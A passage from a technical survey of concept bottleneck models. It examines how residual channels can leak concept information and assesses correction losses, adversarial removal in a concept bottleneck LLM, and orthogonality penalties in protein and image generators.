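Localisation: I(Y;C̄ᵢ|Rᵢ,Ĉ₋ᵢ) ≈ I(Y;Cᵢ|C₋ᵢ)

Here C₋ᵢ stands for the true values of all the other concepts and Ĉ₋ᵢ for their representations. Sufficiency requires R to contain everything that the photograph shows about the species and the concepts omit. Localisation requires each named score to add as much information to the rest of the representation as the true concept adds to the other true concepts. If R already contains bill shape, the bill score adds nothing and localisation fails.

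In the earlier two-bit example, the output was the pair (A,B), A was the named concept, and the residual R was B, (A,B) or A xor B. All three residuals are sufficient, because each determines B once A is known. Localisation requires the score for A to add 1 bit to what R gives. This rules out (A,B), which already contains A, but allows the other two. When R is A xor B, editing A also changes B.

### The correction loss

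To encourage both conditions, Espinosa Zarlenga adds one term to the usual training loss:

L_int = the average of L_Y(f(g(x | C := c)), y) over the training data,

where g(x | C := c) is the representation after every concept has taken its true value. This is the ordinary species loss, computed as if a user had corrected everything. It needs only one more pass through the output layer. Independent training, which fits the output layer to true concepts alone, is the limit as the weight on this term grows.

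The link to sufficiency has a short proof. If the output layer is flexible enough, the lowest loss it can reach from the true concepts and R is

H(Y|C,R) = H(Y|C) − I(Y;R|C).

The data fix H(Y|C), so the network can lower the loss only by raising I(Y;R|C). Minimising the loss therefore pushes I(Y;R|C) towards its upper bound, I(Y;X|C), and reaching that bound is sufficiency. The proof assumes that a correction changes only the concept part, and it does not establish localisation. In the two-bit example, the correction loss can reach zero with any of the three residuals, including the copy.

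The output layer should still learn to read concepts from the bottleneck, because the bill shape there is always correct when this loss is computed. A copy in R has to be inferred from the photograph and is sometimes wrong, so relying on the bottleneck gives a lower loss. Repeating bill shape in R then doesn't lower the loss, though the loss doesn't penalise it either. Espinosa Zarlenga's hypothesis for why R would leave it out is based on *simplicity bias*, the tendency of neural networks to learn the simpler of several solutions that fit the data equally well. A network that keeps bill shape only in the bottleneck should be simpler than one that also encodes it elsewhere.

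One experiment gives it some support. Espinosa Zarlenga trained a network without a concept loss, but overwrote 22 units in its second-to-last layer with the true attributes whenever computing L_int. Afterwards, the units' own values predicted those attributes with an average AUROC of 80.8%, where guessing gives 50%. This is probably because the output layer learns weights suited to the true attributes and applies the same weights to the network's own values, so the network predicts better when those values resemble the attributes. The experiment shows that the chosen units come to encode the concepts, but it doesn't show that the other units stop encoding them.

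In the 2023 benchmark by Zabounidis and colleagues, semi-independent training in effect minimised the correction loss, yet on CIFAR-100 the model without a separation method still learned the superclass in R. Espinosa Zarlenga's set-up differs, since it also trains on predicted concepts and chooses the weight of the new term by how well corrections work on validation data. But simplicity bias evidently can't be relied on to prevent duplication.

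### Concept embedding models and random corrections

Earlier models trained on corrected concepts in a looser form. *Concept Embedding Models* replaces each concept's single score with a vector.

1. For each concept, compute two vectors from the hidden state, c⁺ for "present" and c⁻ for "absent".
2. Compute the probability p̂ that the concept is present from the two vectors together.
3. Pass the mixture p̂c⁺ + (1 − p̂)c⁻ to the output layer.

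Suppose the model gives "hooked bill" a probability of 0.1, and a user knows that the bill is hooked. The correction sets p̂ to 1, so the output layer receives c⁺ instead of 0.1c⁺ + 0.9c⁻. Both vectors depend on the photograph, so the "hooked bill" vector can differ between a hawk and a parrot and carry other information about each bird. A correction changes the weights on the two vectors but doesn't remove this information, so the concept vectors also act as the residual path. With 16 numbers per vector, a common size, 22 concepts pass 352 numbers to the output layer.

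During training, *RandInt* randomly sets each concept's probability to its true value, typically one time in four. When it does, the species loss trains only the vector that matches the truth. Espinosa Zarlenga regards RandInt as an approximate version of the correction loss, L_int. But L_int always corrects every concept, while RandInt, with 22 concepts, corrects five or six at a time on average and practically never all of them.

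*Learning to Receive Help* (2023) criticises RandInt for penalising a wrong answer by the same amount no matter how many corrections came before it. Its alternative simulates sequences of corrections, penalises errors more heavily after longer sequences, and trains a second component to choose which concept to ask about next.

On the reduced bird data, concept embedding models trained without RandInt and hybrids with many free units barely responded to corrections. Adding L_int made both respond strongly. When Espinosa Zarlenga used all 112 attributes, even the models without L_int improved under correction, although the embedding models without RandInt improved very little.

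### Twenty-two concepts and 500 free units

The main test is the comparison mentioned earlier between an independently trained strict bottleneck with 22 attributes (47.61% accuracy) and a hybrid that adds 500 unnamed units (73.31%). The hybrid was also trained with the correction loss, at a weight of 5. It predicted concepts about as well as the strict model, with an average AUROC of 93.65% against 93.90%.

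Espinosa Zarlenga also asked whether the two models used the attributes in the same way. Both have linear output layers, so one can list the five inputs with the largest weights for each species. On average, the hybrid's top five shared 4.31 inputs with the strict model's. Two strict models trained from different random starts shared 4.45. A hybrid trained without the correction loss shared only 2.01 with the strict model. Five inputs picked at random from the hybrid's 522 would share about 0.05 with the strict model's top five. The pattern held for longer and shorter lists.

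These results are good evidence that the named attributes matter to the hybrid's answers. They probably wouldn't reveal a copy of those attributes in the hidden states if the output layer rarely used it, and they might not reveal one even if the output layer used it a good deal.

The AUROC describes only the 22 named scores, so it would be the same whatever the other 500 units contained. The overlap is based on individual weights, so it can miss a copy spread across many units. If 40 free units each repeated "hooked bill" with a weight of 0.05, together they would count as much as a named score with a weight of 2, yet none would come near the top five. The size of a weight also depends on the scale of its input. The free units have no fixed range, so a unit with large values can have a strong effect through a small weight.

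Improvement under correction is also weak evidence against a copy, because a correction sets a concept to what the photograph shows, and an accurate copy in R would already match that value. Setting a concept to a false value would be more revealing, since the copy would then conflict with the edit. Giving the model another bird's attributes or probing the 500 units directly would also be more revealing. Espinosa Zarlenga reports none of these tests.

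### When only some concepts are corrected

Few users would check all 22 attributes, and the correction loss does not cover partly corrected states. Verghese and colleagues tested partial correction with hybrid models on 80 different sets of 50 bird attributes. For each model, they corrected the attributes one at a time in 512 random orders and recorded whether the average loss ever rose above its starting value.

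After training with the correction loss, correcting all 50 attributes lowered the average loss by 0.0019, whereas without it the same corrections raised the loss by 0.0198. But 91.2% of the correction orders still passed through a state that was worse than making no corrections. The harm was usually small, and the worst rise averaged 0.0054.

Their remedy is a second penalty,

L_mono = the average of max(0, loss after one more correction − loss before it),

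which they estimate from random sets of corrected concepts. It changes the residual path and the output layer but not the concept scores, so the model can't reduce the penalty by altering its concept predictions. With both penalties, the share of orders with a harmful state fell to 51.4% and the average worst rise to 0.0004. Species accuracy stayed at about 78% throughout.

Benign leakage doesn't rule out such harm, even in theory. In the proof described earlier, the example where a correction can do unlimited harm meets localisation exactly. It misses sufficiency only by the entropy of the head's errors, which approaches zero as errors become rare.

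### The objections about interpretability and distribution shift

Parisini and colleagues start from the same premise but reach the opposite conclusion. They advise against using a concept-based model when no classifier can predict the answer well from the true concepts and no further labels are available. They accept that unlabelled channels can supply the missing information, but warn that a model may rely on them so much that it becomes an ordinary opaque network.

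The evidence comes from concept embedding models on three artificial datasets. At every setting the researchers tried, the vectors for a concept grouped by the answer to the task as well as by the concept's own yes-or-no value. They would have formed only two clusters if they represented nothing but that value. Training harder on the concepts reduced the information about other concepts in the probabilities p̂ but left more of it in the vectors. The output layer uses the vectors, so a user who inspects only the probabilities can miss information that can affect the model's answer.

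These models could also respond perfectly to corrections while leaking heavily. Parisini and colleagues conclude that a poor response proves leakage, but a good one doesn't rule it out. They identify one way training on corrections could make the response misleadingly good. The network can make the vector for a concept's true state more informative about the answer than the vector for its false state. A correction always selects the true state, so accuracy rises even though the extra information has nothing to do with the concept. They found this effect on one of the three datasets, and it was stronger when random corrections were more frequent.

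Espinosa Zarlenga replies that critics rarely define interpretability testably, and that the hybrid does as well as the strict model by the usual measures. Espinosa Zarlenga adds that a partial explanation is still useful, and that no concept-based model can fully explain its predictions when concepts are missing. I(Y;X|C) doesn't support that last claim, because it concerns explaining the species, not the model. A strict model with hard scores computes its answer only from 22 attributes, so they explain the answer completely, even when it is wrong. Someone auditing the model may want that complete explanation, but someone who mainly wants the right species has good reason to prefer the hybrid.

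The objection about unfamiliar inputs comes partly from Espinosa Zarlenga's own earlier work, *Avoiding Leakage Poisoning* (Espinosa Zarlenga, Dominici and colleagues, 2025), in which test photographs with added noise were still recognisable to a person. In a strict bottleneck, correcting every concept removes the effect of the noise, because each correction replaces the predicted value with a fixed one. In concept embedding models and hybrids, residual information from the noisy photograph remains after the corrections. Even with every concept corrected, embedding models were much less accurate on noisy photographs than on clean ones. The researchers call this *leakage poisoning*.

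Their own model, MixCEM, gives each concept state a fixed vector and adds a residual that depends on the photograph. It multiplies the residual by 1 − H(p̂), where H is the entropy of the concept prediction in bits. The model keeps 92% of the residual at p̂ = 0.99, 53% at 0.9, and none at 0.5. Noise tends to make concept predictions less certain, so it also shrinks the residual. Training includes a loss on the species prediction computed from only the true concepts and the fixed vectors. Unlike L_int, this loss trains the output layer to predict the species without R.

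On the reduced bird data, MixCEM matched the embedding model on clean photographs, with about 74.5% accuracy. With 5% of pixels corrupted and no corrections, MixCEM fell to 29.7% and the embedding model to 24.1%. MixCEM also gained more from corrections on noisy images, though with incomplete concepts it didn't always recover its clean-image accuracy. In 2026, Espinosa Zarlenga agreed that distribution shift and misleading shortcuts were legitimate concerns, but treated shortcuts as a weakness of neural networks in general. Noise that persists after every correction is a more specific problem, because a strict bottleneck doesn't have it.

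### A residual that moves with the concepts

In all these models, correcting a concept does not change the residual information. In the residual stochastic model of Marcou and colleagues, a correction also updates the residual, which is why they want a residual that is neither independent of the concepts nor a copy of them.

For each photograph, the network predicts a joint normal distribution over the log-odds of the concepts, z_c, and of the residual units, z_r. The distribution has means μ_c and μ_r and a covariance matrix Σ, which records how the uncertainty about one value relates to the uncertainty about another. The model draws log-odds from it, turns them into zeros and ones, and passes those to a linear output layer. When a user corrects the concepts, the residual follows the standard rule for conditioning a normal distribution:

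new mean = μ_r + Σ_rc Σ_cc⁻¹ (z_c − μ_c)

new covariance = Σ_rr − Σ_rc Σ_cc⁻¹ Σ_cr.

Suppose a concept has a mean of −1 and a residual unit has a mean of 0, each with a variance of 1, and their covariance is 0.5. A user confirms that the concept is present, and the percentile rule sets its log-odds to 2. This raises the concept by 3, so the residual's mean rises by 0.5 × 3, to 1.5, and its variance falls from 1 to 1 − 0.5², or 0.75. At the mean, the residual unit's probability of being 1 rises from 50% to 82%. The residual would not have moved if the covariance were 0, and it would have moved by the full 3, with no uncertainty left, if the covariance were 1.

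The network predicts a separate covariance matrix for each photograph, which could in principle solve the problem with A xor B. When B is 1, the residual is the opposite of A, so a negative covariance would flip the residual whenever a user flips A, which would preserve B. When B is 0, the covariance would have to be positive.

But the covariance doesn't reveal every copy. Suppose the network predicts the same mean for a residual unit as for "hooked bill" in every photograph, with no covariance between them. The unit then repeats the concept across photographs, but correcting the concept doesn't change the unit. Marcou and colleagues acknowledge that concepts and residuals may be related through their means like this, which would limit the effect of conditioning.

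They trained the model with the correction loss, which they computed after updating the residual, and used 20 residual units by default. The table gives accuracy in percent before any correction.

| Model | Birds, 112 concepts | Birds, 22 concepts | AwA2, 85 concepts | AwA2, 9 concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear classifier on true concepts | 100.0 | 84.9 | 100.0 | 76.2 |
| Ordinary network | 68.6 | 64.8 | 92.9 | 92.5 |
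| Hard bottleneck | 69.6 | 47.9 | 92.3 | 68.2 |
| Stochastic bottleneck, no residual | 71.3 | 49.0 | 91.9 | 68.4 |
| Concept embedding model | 70.5 | 64.8 | 92.6 | 91.9 |
| Residual stochastic, no correction loss | 70.9 | 64.4 | 92.6 | 91.9 |
| Residual stochastic, with correction loss | 71.8 | 68.2 | 92.8 | 91.8 |

With complete concepts the residual makes little difference, and with incomplete ones it adds about 19 points on the birds and 23 on AwA2.

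The two gains seem to have different sources. On AwA2, the model beats the classifier given the true concepts by more than 15 points, so the residual must distinguish animals that share the same nine attributes. On the birds, the model scores below that classifier. Species determines the attributes in these data, so a correct species prediction always matches all 22 true attributes, and the model's predictions match them in at least 68.2% of photographs. The model without a residual classifies 49.0% of photographs correctly. Since even perfect attributes give only 84.9% accuracy, its predictions match the true attributes in roughly 58% of photographs. On the birds, the residual therefore seems to improve the model's information about the named attributes as well as add information beyond them. In the earlier notation, I(R;C|Ĉ) is above zero.

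On the reduced bird data, the model's accuracy passed 90% once every concept was correct. The model also did better than the concept embedding model after the first few corrections, which matters most in practice. On the full AwA2 data, however, it stayed below the classifier that used true concepts, even after every correction.

The size of the residual mattered only without the correction loss. With 20 units, the model responded to corrections either way, though more strongly with the loss. With 500 units and no correction loss, accuracy hardly changed however many concepts the researchers corrected. With the loss, the accuracy curves for 20 and 500 units were similar, and both eventually passed 84.9%, the accuracy from the true attributes alone. A larger residual also requires a much larger covariance matrix. For 22 concepts, the matrix has 903 distinct entries with 20 residual units and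 136,503 with 500.

Corrections to the 500-unit model were ineffective without the correction loss, even though the model could update its residual after each one. Espinosa Zarlenga's hybrid responded well to corrections with the loss and no updating. Most of the benefit with large residuals therefore seems to come from the loss. Measuring what updating adds would require training the same model with the loss and freezing its residual during corrections, but Marcou and colleagues don't report that comparison.

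## Adversarial removal of concepts in the Concept Bottleneck LLM

With the correction loss, a network gains little from using a second copy of a concept, but the loss doesn't delete the copy. *Adversarial training* is meant to delete it by training a classifier to find the concept in the residual path while training the residual path to make that classifier fail. *Concept Bottleneck Large Language Models* (Sun, Oikarinen and colleagues, 2024) uses this method to build a language model that lets users directly set the topic or sentiment of its text. The main version starts from Llama3-8B, an 8-billion-parameter language model.

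### Why a few concept scores can't produce text

A language model writes one *token* (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step, its final layer gives every token in the vocabulary a probability of coming next.

Sun and colleagues' news model has four concepts: world, sport, business and technology. Throughout a match report, the sport score would be high and the others near zero. If the final layer received only those four scores, the model would give nearly the same probabilities for the next word after "The Detroit" as after "won the", and would produce sport words in no sensible order.

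Sun and colleagues therefore place an *unsupervised layer* beside the concept head, as in the hybrid image classifiers. Both take the backbone's hidden state for the text so far as input. The concept head computes one score per concept and sets negative scores to zero. The unsupervised layer computes a longer list of unlabelled numbers. A final linear layer turns the two concatenated lists into token probabilities. The unsupervised layer is the residual path, and it has to supply nearly all the information about grammar and word choice, because the topic provides at most 2 bits.

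### How the model can bypass its concepts

The final layer may rely so much on the unsupervised layer that the concept scores no longer affect the generated text. A user could then set the "sport" score to its maximum and still get business news.

This is likely because the unsupervised layer takes the same hidden state as input as the concept head and can supply the same information. The training loss also favors getting the topic from the unsupervised layer, because it penalizes large weights from the concept scores to the tokens but not those from the unsupervised layer.

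### The five-part loss

Training adds a linear classifier, the *adversary*, which takes the unsupervised layer's output and predicts the concept. Each training step combines the following parts.

1. The concept loss L_c is the cross-entropy between the concept scores and the text's true label. It updates the backbone and the concept head.

2. The token loss L_t is the ordinary language-model loss, the average of −log p(correct next token). It updates the backbone, the concept head, the unsupervised layer and the final layer.

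3. The detection loss trains the adversary. If p_y is the probability that the adversary gives to the true concept, then

 L_d = the average of −log p_y over the texts.

 It updates only the adversary.

4. The negative entropy loss trains against the adversary. If p₁, …, p_C are the adversary's probabilities for the C concepts, then

 L_e = the average of Σₖ pₖ log pₖ over the texts.

 It updates the unsupervised layer and the backbone, but not the adversary.

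5. The weight penalty R(W) applies to the weights W from the concept scores to the tokens.

The total is

L = L_c + L_t + L_e + L_d + λR(W).

L_e is lowest when the adversary gives every concept the same probability. With four topics, a prediction of 70%, 10%, 10% and 10% gives −1.36 bits, and an even split gives −2. If L_e also updated the adversary, training could reach −2 by setting the adversary's weights to zero, without changing the unsupervised layer.

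The backbone receives opposing signals, since L_c rewards hidden states that reveal the topic and L_e rewards an unsupervised output that doesn't. Both objectives can be met if the unsupervised layer discards the part of the hidden state that the concept head uses. The hidden state must still encode the topic for the concept head to predict it. Sun and colleagues remove the adversary after training.

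An older form of adversarial training rewards the network for making the adversary wrong. However, a classifier that always mistakes positive reviews for negative ones still reveals the sentiment to anyone who reverses its answers. Training the adversary's predictions towards an even split avoids this problem, but an even split is the right target only when the concepts are equally common. If 90% of a chatbot's queries are harmless, an adversary that finds nothing in the unsupervised layer should still predict "harmless" with 90% probability, and L_e would penalise that prediction.

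### Steering with and without the adversary

Sun and colleagues trained models on four datasets and used the datasets' own labels as concepts. SST2 contains sentences from film reviews, and Yelp contains customer reviews, both labelled positive or negative. AG News contains news articles on four topics, and DBpedia contains encyclopedia entries on 14 kinds of subject, such as companies, plants and films. They limited Yelp, AG News and DBpedia to 100,000 texts each. According to the code repository, Trustworthy-ML-Lab's *Concept Bottleneck Large Language Models*, they fine-tuned Llama3 with LoRA, a method that trains a small set of added weights instead of the whole network.

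To test steering, they set one concept score to 100 and the others to 0, then let the model write 100 tokens without a prompt. A separate fine-tuned RoBERTa classifier judged whether the text matched the chosen concept.

They measured fluency by *perplexity*, computed with the original Llama3-8B. A perplexity of 13 means that Llama3's prediction of each token was on average as uncertain as a choice among 13 equally likely tokens. Text that isn't fluent can reach about 500.

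| Dataset | Steering by chance | Steering, no adversary | Steering, adversary | Perplexity, no adversary | Perplexity, adversary | Perplexity, ordinary fine-tuned model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST2 | 50% | 57% | 82% | 59.2 | 116.2 | 84.7 |
| Yelp | 50% | 69% | 95% | 12.4 | 13.0 | 6.6 |
| AG News | 25% | 52% | 85% | 17.9 | 18.3 | 12.5 |
| DBpedia | 7% | 21% | 76% | 35.1 | 37.6 | 41.5 |

The chance figures follow from the test's design. If the setting had no effect, the model would write the same mix of texts for every target, so on average one text in C would match its target, regardless of the mix.

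Without the adversary, steering was close to random on SST2, but it succeeded twice as often as chance on AG News and three times as often on DBpedia. Sun and colleagues' description of it as close to random is therefore fair only for SST2, and the final layer did use the concept scores a little. The adversary still made a large difference, ranging from 25 points on SST2 to 55 on DBpedia.

The adversary hardly changed concept accuracy. The highest-scoring concept was the right one for 94.4% to 99.2% of texts with the adversary, and the figures without it differed by at most 0.4 points. Without the adversary, the DBpedia model gave the right concept the highest score 99.3% of the time but followed a steered concept only 21% of the time, so a user who read only the scores would not have seen the problem.

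Adding the adversary raised perplexity by between 2% and 7% on three datasets, but nearly doubled it on SST2. On Yelp, perplexity was already almost twice that of an ordinary fine-tuned model before the adversary was added, so most of the loss of fluency there has another cause.

Steering also worked with two other base models, though less consistently. It succeeded 86% to 93% of the time with Llama2-13B. With Mistral-7B, it succeeded 82% to 85% of the time on three datasets but only 62% on AG News. Sun and colleagues don't report results for either model without the adversary, so the evidence for the adversary's effect comes only from Llama3-8B.

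### How demanding the steering test is

A score of 100 is probably far outside the normal range. The concept loss already gives the right topic a probability of 99% when its score is 5.7 and the other three are 0. Since the final layer is linear, setting "sport" to 100 adds 100 times its weight to the score of every sport word, and even a small weight can then dominate. The test shows that the concept score can control the text when a user sets it very high, but not how much it affects the text at ordinary values.

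The test is also easier because the model starts without a prompt, so the unsupervised layer has no earlier topic to encode. Once the first few sport words appear, the backbone processes them like any other text and tends to stay on the subject. Starting with half a business article and then steering to sport would be a harder test, because a copy of "business" in the unsupervised layer would counteract the steering.

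Sun and colleagues' chatbot comes closer to this. It has two concepts for whether the user's query is harmless or harmful, and two for whether the reply is harmless or toxic. It recognised harmful queries with 99.96% accuracy, and steering the reply succeeded 91.4% of the time. Here the model did have a prompt to respond to, but there is no comparison without the adversary.

The judge can also overestimate how well steering works. Bing and Shao (2026), in *The Illusion of Control*, reran the steering test on the published Yelp model and got exactly the reported 95.0%. They then steered a model of their own with a method that produced broken text, with a perplexity of 432. The same RoBERTa judge still gave it 91.6%, while a different sentiment classifier gave it 50%. Bing and Shao attribute the high score to the judge labeling broken text positive by default. That can't fully explain it, because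 the judge also labeled 83% of the texts meant to be negative as negative, so some sentiment must have survived. This matters little for the Yelp model of Sun and colleagues, whose perplexity was 13, but it is a reason for caution about their SST2 result.

### Whether the unsupervised layer "forgets" the concept

Sun and colleagues write that their method forces the unsupervised layer to forget information related to the concept. They don't report the adversary's final accuracy or check the finished layer by training a new classifier on it. The test scripts listed in the repository cover concept accuracy, steering, perplexity and the final layer's weights, but not the contents of the unsupervised layer. The evidence for forgetting is therefore the improvement in steering.

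That improvement is good evidence that the adversary changed what the final layer uses, since the two versions differ only in the adversarial part and the gaps are too large to be noise. But a model can follow its concept scores and still have a copy of the concept elsewhere. Bing and Shao's own model, for example, feeds a sentiment code into every layer of Llama3-8B, and no part of its loss removes sentiment from the hidden states that Llama3 computes from the text so far. With a better steering method, it scored 96.4% on Yelp, slightly above the adversarially trained model. A likely reason is that during training the code comes from the whole review, including words not yet written, so using it improves the model's predictions.

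The adversary is also linear, so it can miss a nonlinear copy of a concept. For erasure, Belrose and colleagues require the classifier to be at least as flexible as the layers that read the representation. A linear adversary may not meet this condition, because the final layer computes its scores linearly but then converts them into probabilities with a nonlinear function.

For example, suppose one unsupervised unit is 0 in business articles and either +3 or −3, equally often, in sport articles. As with the black-wing unit described earlier, a linear test can't detect the difference. Now suppose the final layer adds the unit's value to the score for "goal" and subtracts it from the score for "match". If each word otherwise has a 1% chance of coming next, the chance that the next word is "goal" or "match" is 2% in a business article and 17% in a sport article. The unit makes sport words more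 likely in sport articles, but the adversary does not penalize it.

The small loss of fluency is another reason to suspect that traces remain. Good predictions of the next word depend on details such as team names and scores, which reveal the topic. The unsupervised layer could avoid revealing it only by encoding these details in a form shared by all topics, such as "the name of an organisation", with the concept score determining which kind. This argument is only suggestive, because the perplexity test measures whether the model's own sentences look plausible, and a model could pass by writing fluent but generic text. Comparing the model's loss on real articles with and without the adversary would be more informative.

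### Classifiers trained after the adversary

The unsupervised layer's output may still encode the topic even when the adversary predicts it only at chance. If the adversary relies on one direction in that output, training can lower L_e by moving the topic to another direction instead of deleting it. The adversary then predicts badly until its weights adjust, and the topic can move again. A new classifier can learn to predict the topic more easily because the layer no longer changes.

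Elazar and Goldberg (2018), in *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data*, found that a new classifier could recover information that an adversary no longer detected. They trained a small network to judge the sentiment of tweets and used an adversary to hide the tweet author's race, which they inferred from dialect. By the end of training, the adversary predicted race with 49.0% accuracy, where chance is 50%. A new classifier with the same architecture, trained on the same data, reached 56.0%, and it reached 59.7% on tweets not used in the adversarial training. Without adversarial training, accuracy was 64.5%, so the method had removed some of the information but not all of it.

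They tried adversaries with up to 8,000 hidden units, heavier weights on the adversarial loss, and several adversaries at once. Five adversaries brought the new classifier down to 54.8%, and ten made the main task impossible to train. No setting removed the attributes completely. All these adversaries had a hidden layer, so they were more flexible than the linear one in the Concept Bottleneck LLM.

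*Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes Revisited* (Barrett, Kementchedjhieva and colleagues, 2019), which Elazar co-wrote, limits part of this result. It repeated the experiments for gender and age. On new authors from the same collection, the new classifiers still beat chance slightly, at 53.7% and 53.5%. On other collections of text, they were indistinguishable from chance in six of eight tests. Barrett and colleagues conclude that the classifiers had learned quirks of one sample. However, classifiers trained on the network without an adversary mostly failed on other collections too, so the follow-up is weak evidence of how well adversarial removal works. It also didn't retest race, which had produced the highest accuracy in the original study. News topics are much easier to recognise than an author's gender, so more information would have to be removed from the unsupervised layer.

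Recent work on concept erasure after training suggests the same conclusion. *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure* (Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti, 2026) argues that existing methods remain vulnerable to nonlinear classifiers because they don't capture the full dependence between a representation and the attribute being erased. Simai and colleagues add that earlier nonlinear methods remove more than linear ones but offer no formal guarantee and often damage useful information.

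An adversary can cause that damage by targeting the wrong feature. *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* (2022) proves that a classifier can separate two classes by a wider margin when it also uses a correlated feature, if that feature separates the examples closest to the boundary. For example, if most sport articles are in the past tense, the adversary may learn to detect tense. L_e will then push tense out of the unsupervised layer, even though the model needs it to write grammatical sentences.

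A new classifier trained on the finished layer could also confuse tense with sport, making it look as if traces of sport remain. To check the claim of forgetting, one would therefore train both a linear classifier and a small neural network on the frozen unsupervised layer, then test them on news from a different source, including sport articles in the present tense.

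## Orthogonal embeddings in concept bottleneck protein models

Adversarial training needs a second classifier that adapts as the residual path changes. A method that takes less compute penalises any direction that the concept vector and the residual vector share. In *Concept Bottleneck Language Models For Protein Design*, Ismail, Oikarinen and colleagues (2025) built a protein model with this kind of penalty.

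### Filling in hidden amino acids

A protein is a chain of amino acids, which come in 20 standard kinds. A masked protein language model learns by hiding some of the amino acids and predicting them from the rest. In the concept bottleneck version, the concepts are measurable properties of a whole protein, such as its electric charge or its hydrophobicity (how strongly it avoids water). Each concept has its own unit, and a linear mapping connects the concept values to the predicted amino acids. The models range from 24 million to 3 billion parameters and have more than 700 concepts.

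The charge of a chain of 300 amino acids gives almost no information about which one belongs at position 57, just as the topic of a news article doesn't determine its next word. The model therefore joins two vectors. The *known embedding* comes from the concept values, and the *unknown embedding*, which is the residual path R, carries everything else needed for the prediction.

To edit a protein with a masked model, a user hides part of the chain, sets a concept to a new value and has the model fill in the hidden part. Ismail and colleagues report that their model changed the chosen property three times as much as the baselines. They also found that it predicted natural proteins about as well as ordinary masked models, so the bottleneck reduced general quality very little. Neither result shows whether an edit leaves the other properties unchanged or whether the edited protein still looks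 natural.

Some side effects are chemically hard to avoid. Replacing a leucine with a lysine raises a protein's charge by about 1 at neutral pH. On a standard hydrophobicity scale, leucine scores 3.8 and lysine −3.9, so the swap also lowers the average score of a chain of 100 amino acids by 0.077. The model could offset this with other swaps, but if it doesn't, the change in hydrophobicity wouldn't by itself show that the embeddings are entangled.

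### The image generators behind the design

Ismail, Adebayo and colleagues (2024) introduced the design in *Concept Bottleneck Generative Models*, where they put a bottleneck inside three kinds of image generator. They started from the concept embedding model described earlier and added one more vector for everything the named concepts don't cover, since nobody can list everything that makes up a picture of a face.

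To test steering, they generated 1,000 images in which a classifier did not detect a concept, turned the concept on, and counted how often the classifier then detected it. With eight concepts on the CelebA face dataset, their version of a *generative adversarial network* (a generator trained to produce output that a second network classifies as real) succeeded 25.6% of the time, compared with 9.2% for the better of two conventional versions. With all 40 concepts, the figures were 23.1% and 2.9%.

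So about three edits in four still failed. Success also varied between concepts, at 53.7% for "male" but only 8.2% for "mouth open", where a conventional version did better, at 13.5%. Ratios can make such results look stronger than they are. On bird images, another of their generators succeeded about nine times as often as its baseline, but the rates were only 10.7% and 1.2%. The protein model's threefold advantage is also relative to its baselines, so its usefulness depends on how far those baselines moved the property.

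### The three losses

The protein model's training loss has the same form as that of the image generators:

L = L_mask + α L_concept + β L_orth,

where α and β set the weights of the second and third terms.

L_mask is the average of −log p(correct amino acid | visible amino acids) over the hidden positions. It trains the model to predict the hidden amino acids. The image generators use their own task loss instead.

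L_concept measures the error in the concept values. For a continuous property such as charge, the method from the image work is to scale it to between 0 and 1 and use the squared error, (ĉ − c)². For yes-or-no concepts, L_concept is the usual cross-entropy.

L_orth is the *orthogonality loss*. If w is the known embedding and u the unknown one, it is the average over examples of

|w · u| / (‖w‖ ‖u‖),

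the absolute cosine of the angle between them. It is 0 when the vectors are perpendicular and 1 when they lie along the same line. The image generators have a separate w for each concept and average over those as well. Dividing by the lengths means that the network can't reduce this loss by shrinking u, as it can with the cross-correlation penalty in image classifiers.

Ismail and colleagues trained all the parts of the image generators together. Independent training, described earlier for the bird classifiers, can keep the main task from adding extra information to the concept values, but it doesn't limit what the unknown embedding contains. In this design, only L_orth is meant to do that.

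### Removing the orthogonality loss

A direct test of the loss comes from the image work, where the researchers removed one component at a time from the adversarial generator.

| Version | Successful edits |
|---|---|
| Complete model | 25.6% |
| No orthogonality loss | 19.9% |
| No unknown embedding | 16.5% |
| No concept loss | 11.0% |

Removing the orthogonality loss lowered the success rate of edits by 5.7 points, a large drop given that runs of the complete model varied by about half a point. The last row suggests that the drop matters more than it seems to. Without a concept loss, nothing ties a unit to its concept, yet 11.0% of the edits still "succeeded", probably because almost any disturbance adds the concept to some images. Measured above that 11.0%, the orthogonality loss raised the success rate from 8.9 points to 14.6.

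The unknown embedding was essential for image quality. The main models scored between 8 and 9.5 on a standard measure of the distance between generated and real images, where lower is better. Removing the unknown embedding raised the score to 44.1.

This experiment measures only whether the chosen concept appeared, not what else changed in the picture or whether the unknown embedding still contained the concept. The orthogonality loss could therefore have improved steering without removing the concept from that embedding.

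### Perpendicular copies

Ismail and colleagues introduced the loss to stop the unknown embedding from becoming a transformation of the known concepts. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) describes the loss as a way to make the unknown channel encode information distinct from the concepts. A small example shows that the loss can't guarantee this.

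Let a be +1 for a positively charged protein and −1 for a negatively charged one, with both equally common. Suppose the known embedding is (a, 0) and the unknown embedding is (0, a). Their dot product is a·0 + 0·a = 0 for every protein, so the orthogonality loss is zero, its lowest possible value. But either vector alone determines the sign of the charge.

The loss does not detect the copy because it compares the two vectors position by position, one protein at a time. Duplication is a pattern across proteins, in which one vector changes whenever the other does.

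The loss can also heavily penalise two independent vectors. Let b be another fair choice between +1 and −1, independent of a, and suppose the embeddings are (3, a) and (3, b). The embeddings are independent, but they point in nearly the same direction because both contain the constant 3. Their cosine is (9 + ab)/10, which is either 1.0 or 0.8.

| Known embedding | Unknown embedding | Orthogonality loss per example | Bits shared |
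|---|---|---|---|
| (a, 0) | (a, 0) | 1 | 1 |
| (a, 0) | (0, a) | 0 | 1 |
| (3, a) | (3, b) | 0.8 or 1.0 | 0 |
| (a, 0) | (0, b) | 0 | 0 |

A network can easily get from the first row to the second if the next layer takes the two vectors side by side, as in the image generators, because that layer has separate weights for each vector. The network can rotate every unknown embedding by 90 degrees and rotate the matching weights to compensate. The loss then falls from its maximum to zero, but the information in the vectors and the model's predictions stay the same.

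The loss can even make the two embeddings dependent. Suppose each embedding is two-dimensional and the known one can point in any direction. The unknown one must turn with it to stay perpendicular, so its direction determines the known embedding's direction up to a sign. The two can be both independent and perpendicular for every protein only if every direction one can take is perpendicular to every direction the other can take, as in the last row of the table.

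### Why the penalty may still help

A linear output layer limits the damage that a copy can do. It gives each amino acid a score of the form

p · w + q · u,

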